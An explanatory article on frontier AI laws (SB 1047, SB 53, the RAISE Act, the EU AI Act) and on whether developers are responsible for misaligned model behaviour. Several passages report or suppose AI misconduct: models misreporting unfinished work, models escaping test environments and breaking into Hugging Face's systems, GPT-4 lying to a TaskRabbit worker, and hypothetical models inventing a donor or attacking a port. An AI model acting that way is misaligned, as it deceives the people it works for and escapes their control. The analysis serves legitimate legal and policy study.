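# Frontier AI Laws and Developer Responsibility for Model Failures

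## The dispute over misaligned AI and the laws used to test it

Frontier AI laws put duties on the companies that develop the largest general-purpose AI models. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict early bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten version three months later. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, and the European Union regulates the same kind of model through part of its AI Act.

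A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a letter, write software or operate a web browser. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few companies can afford. The strictest European duties start at 10^25 operations, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University.

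Developers shape a model's behavior through training instead of writing it line by line. They choose the training data, set tasks, reward the outputs that score well, and then test the model to find out what it does. Sometimes it does something nobody wanted. For example, a bookkeeper might ask a model to check 200 invoices against bank statements, and the model might check only 40 but report that all 200 match. Neither the bookkeeper nor the developer asked for a false report, but training may have produced one if the graders rewarded reports that looked complete and could not quickly tell which ones were. Researchers call this misalignment, which means that a model pursues ends or uses means that its developer or user did not intend.

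Failures like the invoice report seem fairly ordinary. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists models that stop early, claim to have finished and leave problems out of their summaries, mostly on large or difficult tasks. The word "misaligned" also covers the intrusion of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

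One can describe the bookkeeper's story as a model lying, or as a company selling a product that certifies work it has not done, after its testers missed the problem or its managers shipped the product anyway. These descriptions may both be true. The dispute is over whether talk of lying models obscures the company's responsibility.

### The criticism

Jurgen Gravestein, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects the word "misaligned" in *The Great Misalignment* (2026) because he thinks it shifts blame for a failure from the company that made the product to the product itself. When a toaster catches fire, the owner calls it faulty, not out of step with human values, and takes it up with the manufacturer. He argues that people should treat a language model the same way, because everything it does results from a training process that people designed and chose to continue. He complains that OpenAI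 carried on after seeing its models hack internal systems during training.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, reaches a similar conclusion by describing how the system works. An ordinary program, called a harness, prompts a language model for the next step in a hacking exercise, carries out whatever the model outputs, feeds back the result and repeats the process, for days if nobody stops it. The model outputs plausible text, which need not respect the purpose of the exercise. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars in the street, the sensible conclusion is that somebody should not have attached the weedwhacker. He also thinks the companies benefit from the story that AI has gone rogue, because a frightened public is better for business than an angry one.

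Much of the criticism shares that suspicion of a motive. In *‘Going rogue’*, a column for Fortune, Ahmed (2026) calls talk of AI escaping or going rogue convenient for technology companies. The column quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, business client and end user each blame someone else. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) raised a similar worry before the current incidents, warning that people may shift responsibility from developers onto a system that seems to have intentions. It borrowed the term "agency washing" for this.

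Brooke Tanner applies the point to legislation in Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026). A rule that refers to an AI "making a decision" blurs the difference between a system's output and an institution's choice to act on it. She wants lawmakers to use "decide" only for people and institutions, and to specify which company sets the system's purpose and thresholds. She also grants that many state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor. A statute can therefore describe a model in human terms and still hold its developer responsible.

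A philosophical argument about responsibility gaps underlies the complaint about words. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) traces a well-known version to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In this version, if an autonomous machine causes harm, the responsibility must fall on its developers, its user or the machine itself. Sparrow argued that none of them can be held responsible, because the developers could not predict the act, the user did not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives a legal version, in which the harm may come about in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee.

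In practice, someone often gets blamed anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system, who had little control over it but takes the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the invoice case, that would be the bookkeeper, who would be blamed for not checking.

### The reply

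Other writers accept the word "misaligned" but blame the developer for failing to align the model. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, unable to recruit enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Weil calls the system misaligned because neither its users nor its creators intended the deceit, but he still wants the responsible company to compensate the victims. He would add punitive damages because the misalignment suggests a risk of much larger harm that no court could compensate.

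*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, also treats the intrusion as misalignment while supporting legal duties for developers. Alexander argues that misalignment was always going to look like this, with a model carrying out an instruction by means nobody wanted. He is answering commentators who played down the intrusion on the ground that the model was only doing what OpenAI told it to do. He welcomes bills in Congress that would make developers publish safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), report critical incidents, submit to audits and keep the ability to switch their models off. The post shows that someone can hold both views, but it is not evidence that legislators reason this way.

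*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* sets Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap against the work of the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who holds that what people call a machine's act is often the joint act of the machine and the humans who design and supervise it, so developers share responsibility. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) traces the widespread doubt about holding developers liable to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. A plaintiff also does not always have to explain how a model works internally. The law professor Anat Lior points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone.

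A forum post from the summer of 2026, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further than most by proposing that both criminal and civil law treat whatever an AI does as the act of the company that deployed it. A commenter objected that if his dog bit someone, he should pay for the stitches, but the law should not treat him as though he had bitten the victim himself. Barring companies from blaming the AI also leaves open which company is liable. Under the proposal, if Google ran another company's open model on its own hardware, Google would be liable, not the model's developer.

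### Where people put the blame

Part of the critics' argument is that people who see a machine as an agent blame its maker less. Psychologists have some evidence on this, but it does not clearly support the critics.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. A later experiment added a developer who had skipped security tests that might have caught the problem. Participants judged the developer to be about as much a cause of the loss as the AI. Adding the developer hardly changed their ratings of the AI but lowered their ratings of the user.

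*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found something closer to the opposite of what the critics fear. Participants who explained their judgments by citing the AI's agency blamed its developers more, and those who thought blaming a machine made no sense tended to blame the developers less.

Neither result fully answers the critics. The 2023 finding compares people with different attitudes, so it does not show how a change of wording would affect any one person. The story in Carro and Lagnado's experiment mentioned the skipped tests, but headlines about rogue models usually leave such details out, which is what the critics object to. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines where blame goes when people can no longer assign it to the machine. Mock jurors divide fault among several parties, including the AI system, and then divide it again without the AI. The paper uses the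 term "blame leakage" for any part of the AI's share that does not pass to the company deploying it. Statutes offer a different kind of evidence, since legislators have to write down who owes what.

### Three kinds of obligation

Gravestein and Weil disagree less than their terms suggest, since Gravestein himself calls misalignment "just another word for faulty design". The two ways of talking seem to differ mostly on whether developers are excused when they don't know how to prevent a failure. Nobody yet knows how to train a model that never outputs a false report, whereas manufacturers know how to build a toaster that does not catch fire, and people who speak of misalignment tend to stress this difference. Whether it excuses the developer depends largely on the type of legal obligation. If a court asks only whether the developer took the usual precautions, an unsolved problem can serve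 as a defense. Weil argues that because the problem is unsolved, the usual precautions may not be good enough, and that a developer who cannot make a model safe should hold it back or pay for the harm it does.

A duty of care requires a developer to act reasonably given the risk, as judged by an outside standard. A procedural duty requires it to take set steps, such as running tests, publishing a document or reporting an incident. Liability for harm requires it to pay the people injured by a failure. The developer of the invoice model might meet all its procedural duties by publishing its test results on time, with the false reports described on page 40. It might still have breached a duty of care by releasing a model with a known fault. A fine for either breach would go to the state, so the bookkeeper would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

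Real laws separate these obligations in this way. SB 53 is mainly procedural. It requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The original RAISE Act went further and prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This is a standard of care that a company could breach before anybody was hurt. Future of Privacy Forum lists the prohibition under "strict liability", but it uses the term loosely. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm however careful it was, while a dispute over whether a risk was "unreasonable" can turn on how careful the developer was.

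According to an article in Lawfare, a developer whose negligence leads to injury or property damage may already owe damages without any frontier AI statute, because ordinary American tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm people their activities foreseeably endanger. Weil thinks this protects people less than it appears to. After a car accident, courts consider whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. By analogy, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably win, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. He therefore prefers strict liability, the rule for dynamite and pet tigers, under which the owner pays for harm regardless of precautions.

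### Questions for each law

The reply predicts that lawmakers who take misaligned AI seriously will put duties on the companies that build it. Five questions test whether a given statute fits this prediction.

- Whom does it bind? Duties on the developer support the reply. Duties on users alone would build Elish's crumple zone into law.
- Which model behavior counts? A statute might cover only misuse by criminals and leave out harm that a model causes without anyone asking for it. Misalignment would then fall outside the law altogether.
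- What must the developer do, before a failure and after one?
- What does a breach cost, and who collects the money?
- May the developer answer that the model did it? An employer generally cannot escape a claim by pointing out that the employee made the decision, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* argues for the same rule when a company deploys an AI agent.

The strongest evidence against the reply would be a law that gives developers immunity for their models' autonomous behavior. Such a law would adopt the reasoning the critics object to, that developers owe nothing because models can act against their wishes. A statute that does not address the question is weaker evidence, because it leaves the courts to decide whether to accept that defense.

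Purely procedural laws are harder to assess. They bind the developer and create records that a regulator or plaintiff can use later. But Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, object to a "safety" narrative that treats harms as malfunctions and answers them with technical fixes and disclosure, whereas an "accountability" narrative would bring in outside oversight. They write about the harm people suffer in relationships with humanlike chatbots rather than about hacking, but their objection applies to both. A critic could argue that a law made up of disclosure duties is the outcome that talk of misalignment was supposed to produce.

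Legislators may impose duties on developers because developers are few, rich and easy to find, regardless of what the legislators believe about misaligned AI. The text of a statute can show who is responsible, but its drafting history is needed to establish why legislators chose them.

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047, objecting that it singles out models by size and cost and not by use |
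| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the original RAISE Act |
| August 2, 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs the original RAISE Act, on condition that the legislature amends it |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act, which replaces the original |
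| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| August 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to enforce the general-purpose model duties |
| January 1, 2027 | The amended RAISE Act takes effect |

Neither the original RAISE Act, with its ban on unreasonably risky deployment, nor SB 1047 ever took effect, so they show what legislators were willing to pass but not how such rules work in practice. The American laws that survived resemble one another. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that New York copied central definitions from SB 53, and Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026) counts Illinois among the states that SB 53 inspired. Congress could still displace all of these laws, and Cooley reported that in March 2026 the White House was urging it to override state AI laws.

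## Which company the law counts as the developer

Frontier AI laws put most of their duties on the company that trained the model. They identify this company by how much computing it used, how much it spent or how much it earns. Before the model causes any harm, another company may adapt it or build it into a product, and a contractor may test it.

### The thresholds

SB 1047 would have applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to the final text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). A company could also have become a developer by fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new data) with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation counts but not the dollar amounts. In *Guide to SB 1047*,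 thezvi, who supported the bill, expected the dollar amounts to become the real limit as computing got cheaper.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the training cost. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large" frontier developer, whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework. Counting affiliates stops a rich group from avoiding this duty by putting its model in a small subsidiary. The legislature wanted to spare "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue test would also exempt a new company that had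 raised billions from investors and trained one of the strongest models in the world, if it had sold very little.

The amended RAISE Act uses the same numbers (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The original Act used spending instead, defining a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). Under that definition, the new company with investors but few sales would have owed the full duties.

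EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained using more than 10^25 operations. CSET lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above this threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. A provider may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

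| Law | Models covered | Who owes the fullest duties | When a fine-tuner becomes a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Any developer of a covered model | At 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Original RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or copied from such a model by distillation for over $5 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models | No separate rule |
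| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | When its own training passes 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act | Roughly 10^23 operations and up | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 | When it uses over a third of the original model's training computing |

All of these duties fall on people or organizations. SB 1047 and both versions of the RAISE Act define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental group. SB 53 does not define the word, but it describes a large frontier developer as having affiliates, annual revenue and a website, so the developer is almost certainly not the model itself. The European definition of a provider also includes public authorities. Three of the American texts describe artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", but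 none makes the system itself responsible for anything. The law therefore does not treat the machine as the culprit, which is the crudest version of what critics fear. That still leaves the question of which organization is responsible when several have handled the model.

### A fine-tuned model attacks a port

Suppose Company A, with $2 billion in annual revenue, trains a model using 2×10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million. It releases the model with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Company B spends $200,000 fine-tuning a copy to maintain computer networks. Without being instructed to, B's version then breaks into a port operator's systems and wrecks equipment worth over $1 billion.

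**SB 1047.** Responsibility would probably have stayed with A. thezvi reads the bill as keeping the original developer responsible for cheaper fine-tunes and making the fine-tuner responsible for expensive ones. A would have had to test in advance for the risks of other people's modifications and take reasonable care to prevent those modifications from leading to critical harm. If B had spent $12 million and used 4×10^25 operations, B would have become the developer and taken on these duties for its own version. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, similarly said in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* that a developer would not be liable once somebody else had significantly fine-tuned its model.

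The bill's wording was less clear than these summaries suggest. Its list of "derivatives" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3×10^25 operations. Read literally, this excludes B's $200,000 version, unless it counts as a copy "combined with other software". The drafters presumably didn't intend this, since the list included unmodified copies. A could still have been liable on the ground that its original model had "materially enabled" the attack.

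Even on the broader reading, A would not have had to shut down B's copy and probably would not have had to report the attack, because these duties covered only derivatives under A's control. B was not a developer, so it had no duty to report the attack.

Under the original RAISE Act, B would have had no duties because it had not spent $100 million on training. Before releasing the model, A would have had to consider whether people could modify it dangerously, and to withhold it if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. Publishing the weights would not have passed these duties to B. They would have passed only if A transferred all its intellectual property rights, as in an outright sale.

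A might have pointed to a clause about harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm did not count as the result of A's activities unless those activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and A could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The clause would have helped A if an engineer at B had aimed the model at the port. It would have helped less here because no human intended the attack, although A could have argued that the fine-tuning was itself the intervening conduct.

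Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, A must publish its safety framework and summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk when it releases the model. Since "deploying" a model includes making it available for modification, A can't reasonably leave fine-tuning out of the assessment. B is not a frontier developer because it did not itself use 10^26 operations. B's version may still be a frontier model, because a model's count includes the original training run.

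A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models". If B's version still counts as one of A's models, A must report the attack. Otherwise neither company has to report it, and the state may learn of the attack only if the port operator uses the reporting channel that both laws provide for the public.

Selling the model creates another gap. Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who trained a model, so buying a finished one does not make a company a frontier developer. New York requires a new filing when ownership changes, but only from large frontier developers. The original Act's rule on transfers would have covered the buyer.

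**The EU AI Act.** A is the provider. The Act excuses some open models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, such as A's. A must therefore assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. B becomes a provider only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into A's model, or about 6.7×10^25 operations. If A has not disclosed its total and B cannot estimate it, the European Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 operations, a threshold twenty times lower in this example. B's project falls well below both thresholds.

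The Commission justifies the rule by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. It concedes that few modifications currently qualify, and its *General FAQ* presents this as a way to let most companies build on existing models freely. It is less clear how far A's continuing duties extend to a copy that B has altered and A cannot reach. B may have separate duties as the provider of the AI system built on the model. If A supplies the model to B abroad under a licence that clearly excludes use in the EU, and B sells a product containing it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats B as the model's provider.

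B's $200,000 fine-tune does not make B a developer under any of these laws, even though B gave the model its task and was the only company that could switch that copy off. A's duties mostly have to take effect before release, because A cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

B could also distill A's model, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs so that it picks up similar abilities. The original RAISE Act classed a distilled model as a frontier model if the computing cost over $5 million, but the Act applied only to companies that had spent $100 million in total. A newcomer who distilled A's model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. New York dropped the distillation rule in the amended Act, and SB 53 has no equivalent. In Europe, companies need not count the computing that went into training the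 larger model, although they must count what they use to generate private training data. The distilled model could therefore stay below 10^25 operations, in which case it would count as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission designated it as one.

### When a contractor runs the test

Meta attributed test breakouts in 2026 to a misconfiguration by its contractor Irregular. An evaluator is supposed to keep a model inside a closed environment, and a wrong setting can leave it connected to real systems. Meta blamed people rather than a rogue machine, as critics of the word "misaligned" ask, but it blamed a different company from the one that trained the model and arranged the test.

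None of the laws would make an evaluator the developer, since it has not trained the model. It is harder to say whether the developer's duties apply during the test.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to make senior staff responsible for ensuring that contractors followed its safety protocol. It would also have voided contract terms that shifted the developer's liability to customers. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", so a dispute over a breakout might have depended on whether a badly configured test was reasonable.

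Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, giving a model to an outside company mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report first. This seems sensible, because otherwise developers would have a reason to avoid outside testing. The duty to report a critical safety incident has no such exception. It depends on whose model was involved, so Meta could not avoid it by saying that Irregular had configured the test. Irregular would not have to report to the state. A large developer must also follow its own published framework, and if it promised secure testing there, a contractor's mistake could put it in breach.

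Both versions of New York's RAISE Act allow a large developer to assert that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. Meta could name Irregular under this provision, but the provision concerns responsibility for injury and damage and does not remove the duty to report.

In the EU, the answer depends partly on whether the model is already on the market. If it is, the provider must manage systemic risk throughout the model's life, even if it hires a contractor to test the model. The law is less clear about unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development, yet the European Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run and expects some notifications before training is complete. The Commission has also said it will consider outside evaluators' inexperience when it enforces the rules.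 A provider might therefore get some leniency for a contractor's mistake, but the contractor would not become the provider.

### Regulating models or applications

The AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks laws like SB 1047 bind the wrong company and should instead deal with Company B, which decided what the model was for. Writing in Time shortly before the bill reached Newsom, he compared a general-purpose model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Because the motor's maker cannot guarantee that no customer will build a bomb, Ng would regulate the finished products. In a statement to the US Senate, he gave examples of what such rules should achieve, including safe medical devices and underwriting software that does not discriminate.

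Ng also worried about open models, which outside researchers need to find safety problems. Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li argued that companies would not build on a model that its developer might have to shut down, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argued that an earlier draft would miss nearly all large models as written, and that fixing that gap would block large open-source ones. The final text answered Li's objection by limiting shutdown to copies that the developer controlled, but part of the difficulty remained. If A had to take reasonable care over what strangers might do with its weights, and could not correct the model after release, a cautious lawyer might have told A not to release it.

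Wiener replied that the bill encouraged companies to reduce risks before a model reached the many businesses that would build on it. A developer can test a model before anyone else has it, and can retrain it if the tests go badly. On its own, a customer that uses a closed model through the developer's servers can only test the model it gets and decide how to use it. The argument is weaker for open weights, because B can test and retrain its own copy. Still, a company with a $200,000 budget is unlikely to repeat the safety work behind a $150 million model.

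The motor comparison also fits misuse better than misalignment. Someone who builds a bomb chooses to do so, and the law can punish them for it. In the port example, B wanted its networks maintained, so a rule against using AI for hacking would not have required B to do anything differently. A rule about applications, such as a limit on how much access B could give the model, might have helped. European law regulates both the makers of AI systems and the providers of the models inside them, so legislators do not have to choose between binding A and B.

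## How the laws describe dangerous model behavior

A developer's duties under these laws cover only the harms that the laws define. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use the term "catastrophic risk" and define it in nearly identical words, while SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used "critical harm". These definitions determine whether a law covers damage that a model does without anyone asking it to. They also contain most of the wording that critics of the term "misaligned" would object to, such as references to models "evading" control.

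### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

The definition in SB 53, in AGORA's copy, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. Under this wording, the company's conduct is what contributes to any deaths, though it need not be the only or main cause.

The word "development" matters because a model can do damage while its developer is still training it. The original RAISE Act listed only use, storage and release, so a developer could have argued that training does not count as use.

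The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. An earlier version of SB 53 set the first figure at more than 100 deaths, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Property can be intangible, so wiped financial records might count. Both states exclude lost equity value, so a fall in a company's share price does not count.

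All of this harm must come from a single incident. If a model took $200 from each of six million people over a year, the loss would be $1.2 billion, but the developer's lawyers would probably argue that these were six million separate incidents. SB 1047 avoided this problem for hacking by including a "series of cyberattacks".

The sentence ends with what the model must be doing in the incident:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
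- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explains the choice by comparing frontier models with older technology. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the information and guide the person through making one. This comparison explains the weapons clause well, but it explains the clause on evading control less well, because search engines had no controller to evade. For that clause, the committee relies on the fact that models can operate with little or no human prompting.

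Only the weapons clause is mainly about misuse. The clause on unsupervised conduct covers a model that steals on a thief's instructions, but it also covers a model that steals while doing an innocent task. It can even treat autonomous conduct more strictly than misuse. A hacker who directs a model through each step of a cyberattack is supervising it, so the attack falls outside that clause. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave the hacker "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure.

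In the port example, under SB 53's definition, Company A's release of the model can be described as contributing to the loss, and the break-in by Company B's version as how the loss happened. The legislature connects the two in the same way in its findings, where it expresses concern about catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" unless developers work with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". These findings explain the law's purpose but do not impose a duty.

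### Critical harm in the earlier texts

AGORA's copy of SB 1047 defines critical harm as harm "caused or materially enabled by a covered model". The definition mentions the developer only in an exclusion for harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or enable. The original RAISE Act instead includes the developer's conduct in the main clause of its definition.

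| | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | No separate clause | Any attack without meaningful supervision |
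| Crimes used for comparison | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Human involvement in that conduct | "Limited" | No "meaningful" intervention | No "meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Evading control | No separate clause | A subject for testing | A separate clause |
| Other harms | Those of comparable severity | None | None |

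The change in the list of crimes could exclude some deadly but ordinary malfunctions. Suppose hospitals let a model set drug doses without checking them, and it kills 120 patients by continuing to prescribe overdoses after nurses have entered warnings. A doctor who recklessly did the same would ordinarily be charged with manslaughter. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have covered that crime, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act list murder and assault and leave out manslaughter. The model also has not helped with a weapon, attacked a computer system or clearly evaded anyone's control, so the deaths could fall outside the definition.

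SB 1047 might also have covered the overdoses through its clause on other grave harms of comparable severity. Its successors have no such clause. This gap is awkward because California's findings mention malfunctions, and because one might expect models that skip work and hide problems to repeat an undramatic malfunction on a large scale.

Some supporters of SB 1047 thought its threshold was too high. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version of the bill, quotes the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The institute wanted to drop the $500 million figure for hacking and autonomous crime because a developer could hardly predict in preliminary testing whether an attack would cause $500 million in damage or $50 million. SB 53 raised the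 figure to $1 billion.

### "If committed by a human"

A serious crime usually consists of an act and a state of mind. Someone who walks out of a restaurant with another customer's coat has stolen it only if she knew it wasn't hers. To apply this test to a model that takes money, legislators would have had to decide whether a model can know or intend anything. They avoided this by comparing the model's conduct with a human's. If it would be theft for a person to do the same thing, the laws cover the conduct, and nobody has to find the model guilty.

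The California legislature changed this comparison to human crime several times. In April 2024, SB 1047 covered a model that autonomously did something that "would be criminal if done by a human", which could have included minor offenses. By June, the conduct had to amount to a serious or violent felony if done by a human "with the requisite mental state", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The final version dropped that phrase and instead specified crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. These terms describe what must be proved to convict a person. They exclude offenses that someone can commit without fault, and they do not imply that a model has intentions.

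People who describe the laws often leave out the comparison. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, from the campaign for the bill, refers to "autonomously executed criminal activity". The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 likewise refers to models' potential to "commit crimes". Neither bill makes a model a legal person, so prosecutors could charge only people and companies.

Models have already deceived people during harmless tasks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision.

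Suppose a charity asks a model to raise money after an earthquake and leaves it to run the campaign. The model tells supporters by email that an anonymous donor will match every gift, but there is no such donor. People give $40 million, and all of it reaches the charity. A human fundraiser who invented the donor to bring in gifts could be guilty of theft by false pretense, even though the money went to a good cause. The model's conduct therefore seems to fit the category, and a court does not need to consider whether the model wanted anything.

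The comparison becomes harder if the court has to decide what the imagined human believed. A fundraiser who sincerely believed in the matching donor would have made a mistake, not committed a theft. If the model's logs contain the line "no donor exists, but the claim will increase gifts", the obvious comparison is with a liar. If the false claim simply appeared, as false citations do in chatbot answers, the developer could argue for a comparison with the honest fundraiser. The June 2024 draft would have avoided this argument by requiring the court to assume the guilty state of mind. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not specify what to assume. Under these laws, a court does not have to decide whether a model has a mind, but it may still have to search the model's logs for something that looks like intent.

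The charity's $40 million is far below the threshold, and staff review of the emails before they went out might count as meaningful oversight. Donors would have to rely on ordinary law. But a catastrophic risk includes harm that hasn't happened yet, so a large developer has to consider whether its model could commit a billion-dollar fraud before one occurs.

### Does the wording treat the model as an actor?

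Critics could quote several passages in frontier AI legislation that describe the model as the one acting. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, reportable incidents include a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", which makes the company sound like the victim of its own product. SB 1047 would have required developers to take care that a model's actions, and the critical harms resulting from them, could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to the model. An early draft of that bill went further and would have barred developers from beginning training if there was an unreasonable risk that "the covered model itself" might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

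Describing an event is different from deciding who must deal with it. A law can refer to water escaping from a reservoir and make the reservoir's owner pay for the flood without implying that the water had intentions. Similarly, these statutes describe models as deceiving or evading, but they require the developer to assess, publish or report. This distinction makes the attribution clause look less suspicious. The April 2024 version called for harms to be traceable to the model "and any user responsible", so its purpose was to help people find the source of a harm. Once investigators know which model was involved, they can usually identify the company that trained it.

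SB 1047 is the best evidence that describing a model as the cause of harm need not weaken developers' obligations. It used such language more directly than SB 53 does, and it would have imposed stricter duties on developers. Four related American texts are a small sample, but in them, describing models as acting did not go with weaker obligations.

The distinction settles who owes a duty, but a critic could accept that the law names the right party and still object that it requires too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law does not require a company to mitigate a substantial catastrophic risk, even one it has identified in a system already in use.

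The choice of words may also affect which events the laws cover. Suppose an engineer orders a model to stop, but an unplugged cable keeps the order from reaching the harness that runs it, and the model carries on for six hours and causes a disaster. The developer has lost control of the model, but could argue that the model did not "evade" control because evading requires some maneuver by the model. A court might well reject this argument, since neither state's law defines the word and the clause is meant to deal with models that nobody can stop. A phrase such as "operating outside the control of its developer or user" would have prevented the argument. The critics are concerned about companies blaming the machine, whereas this developer would be using the lifelike verb to deny that a covered event had happened.

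Others may describe even a carefully worded statute in different terms. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, lists "deliberate evasion of safeguards" among the incidents SB 53 covers, but the statute's definition does not contain the word "deliberate". A reader of the summary could reasonably conclude that California had legislated about AI models that scheme. Whether a company can use such a description as a defense in court is a separate issue, which California addressed in another bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025).

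### Exclusions

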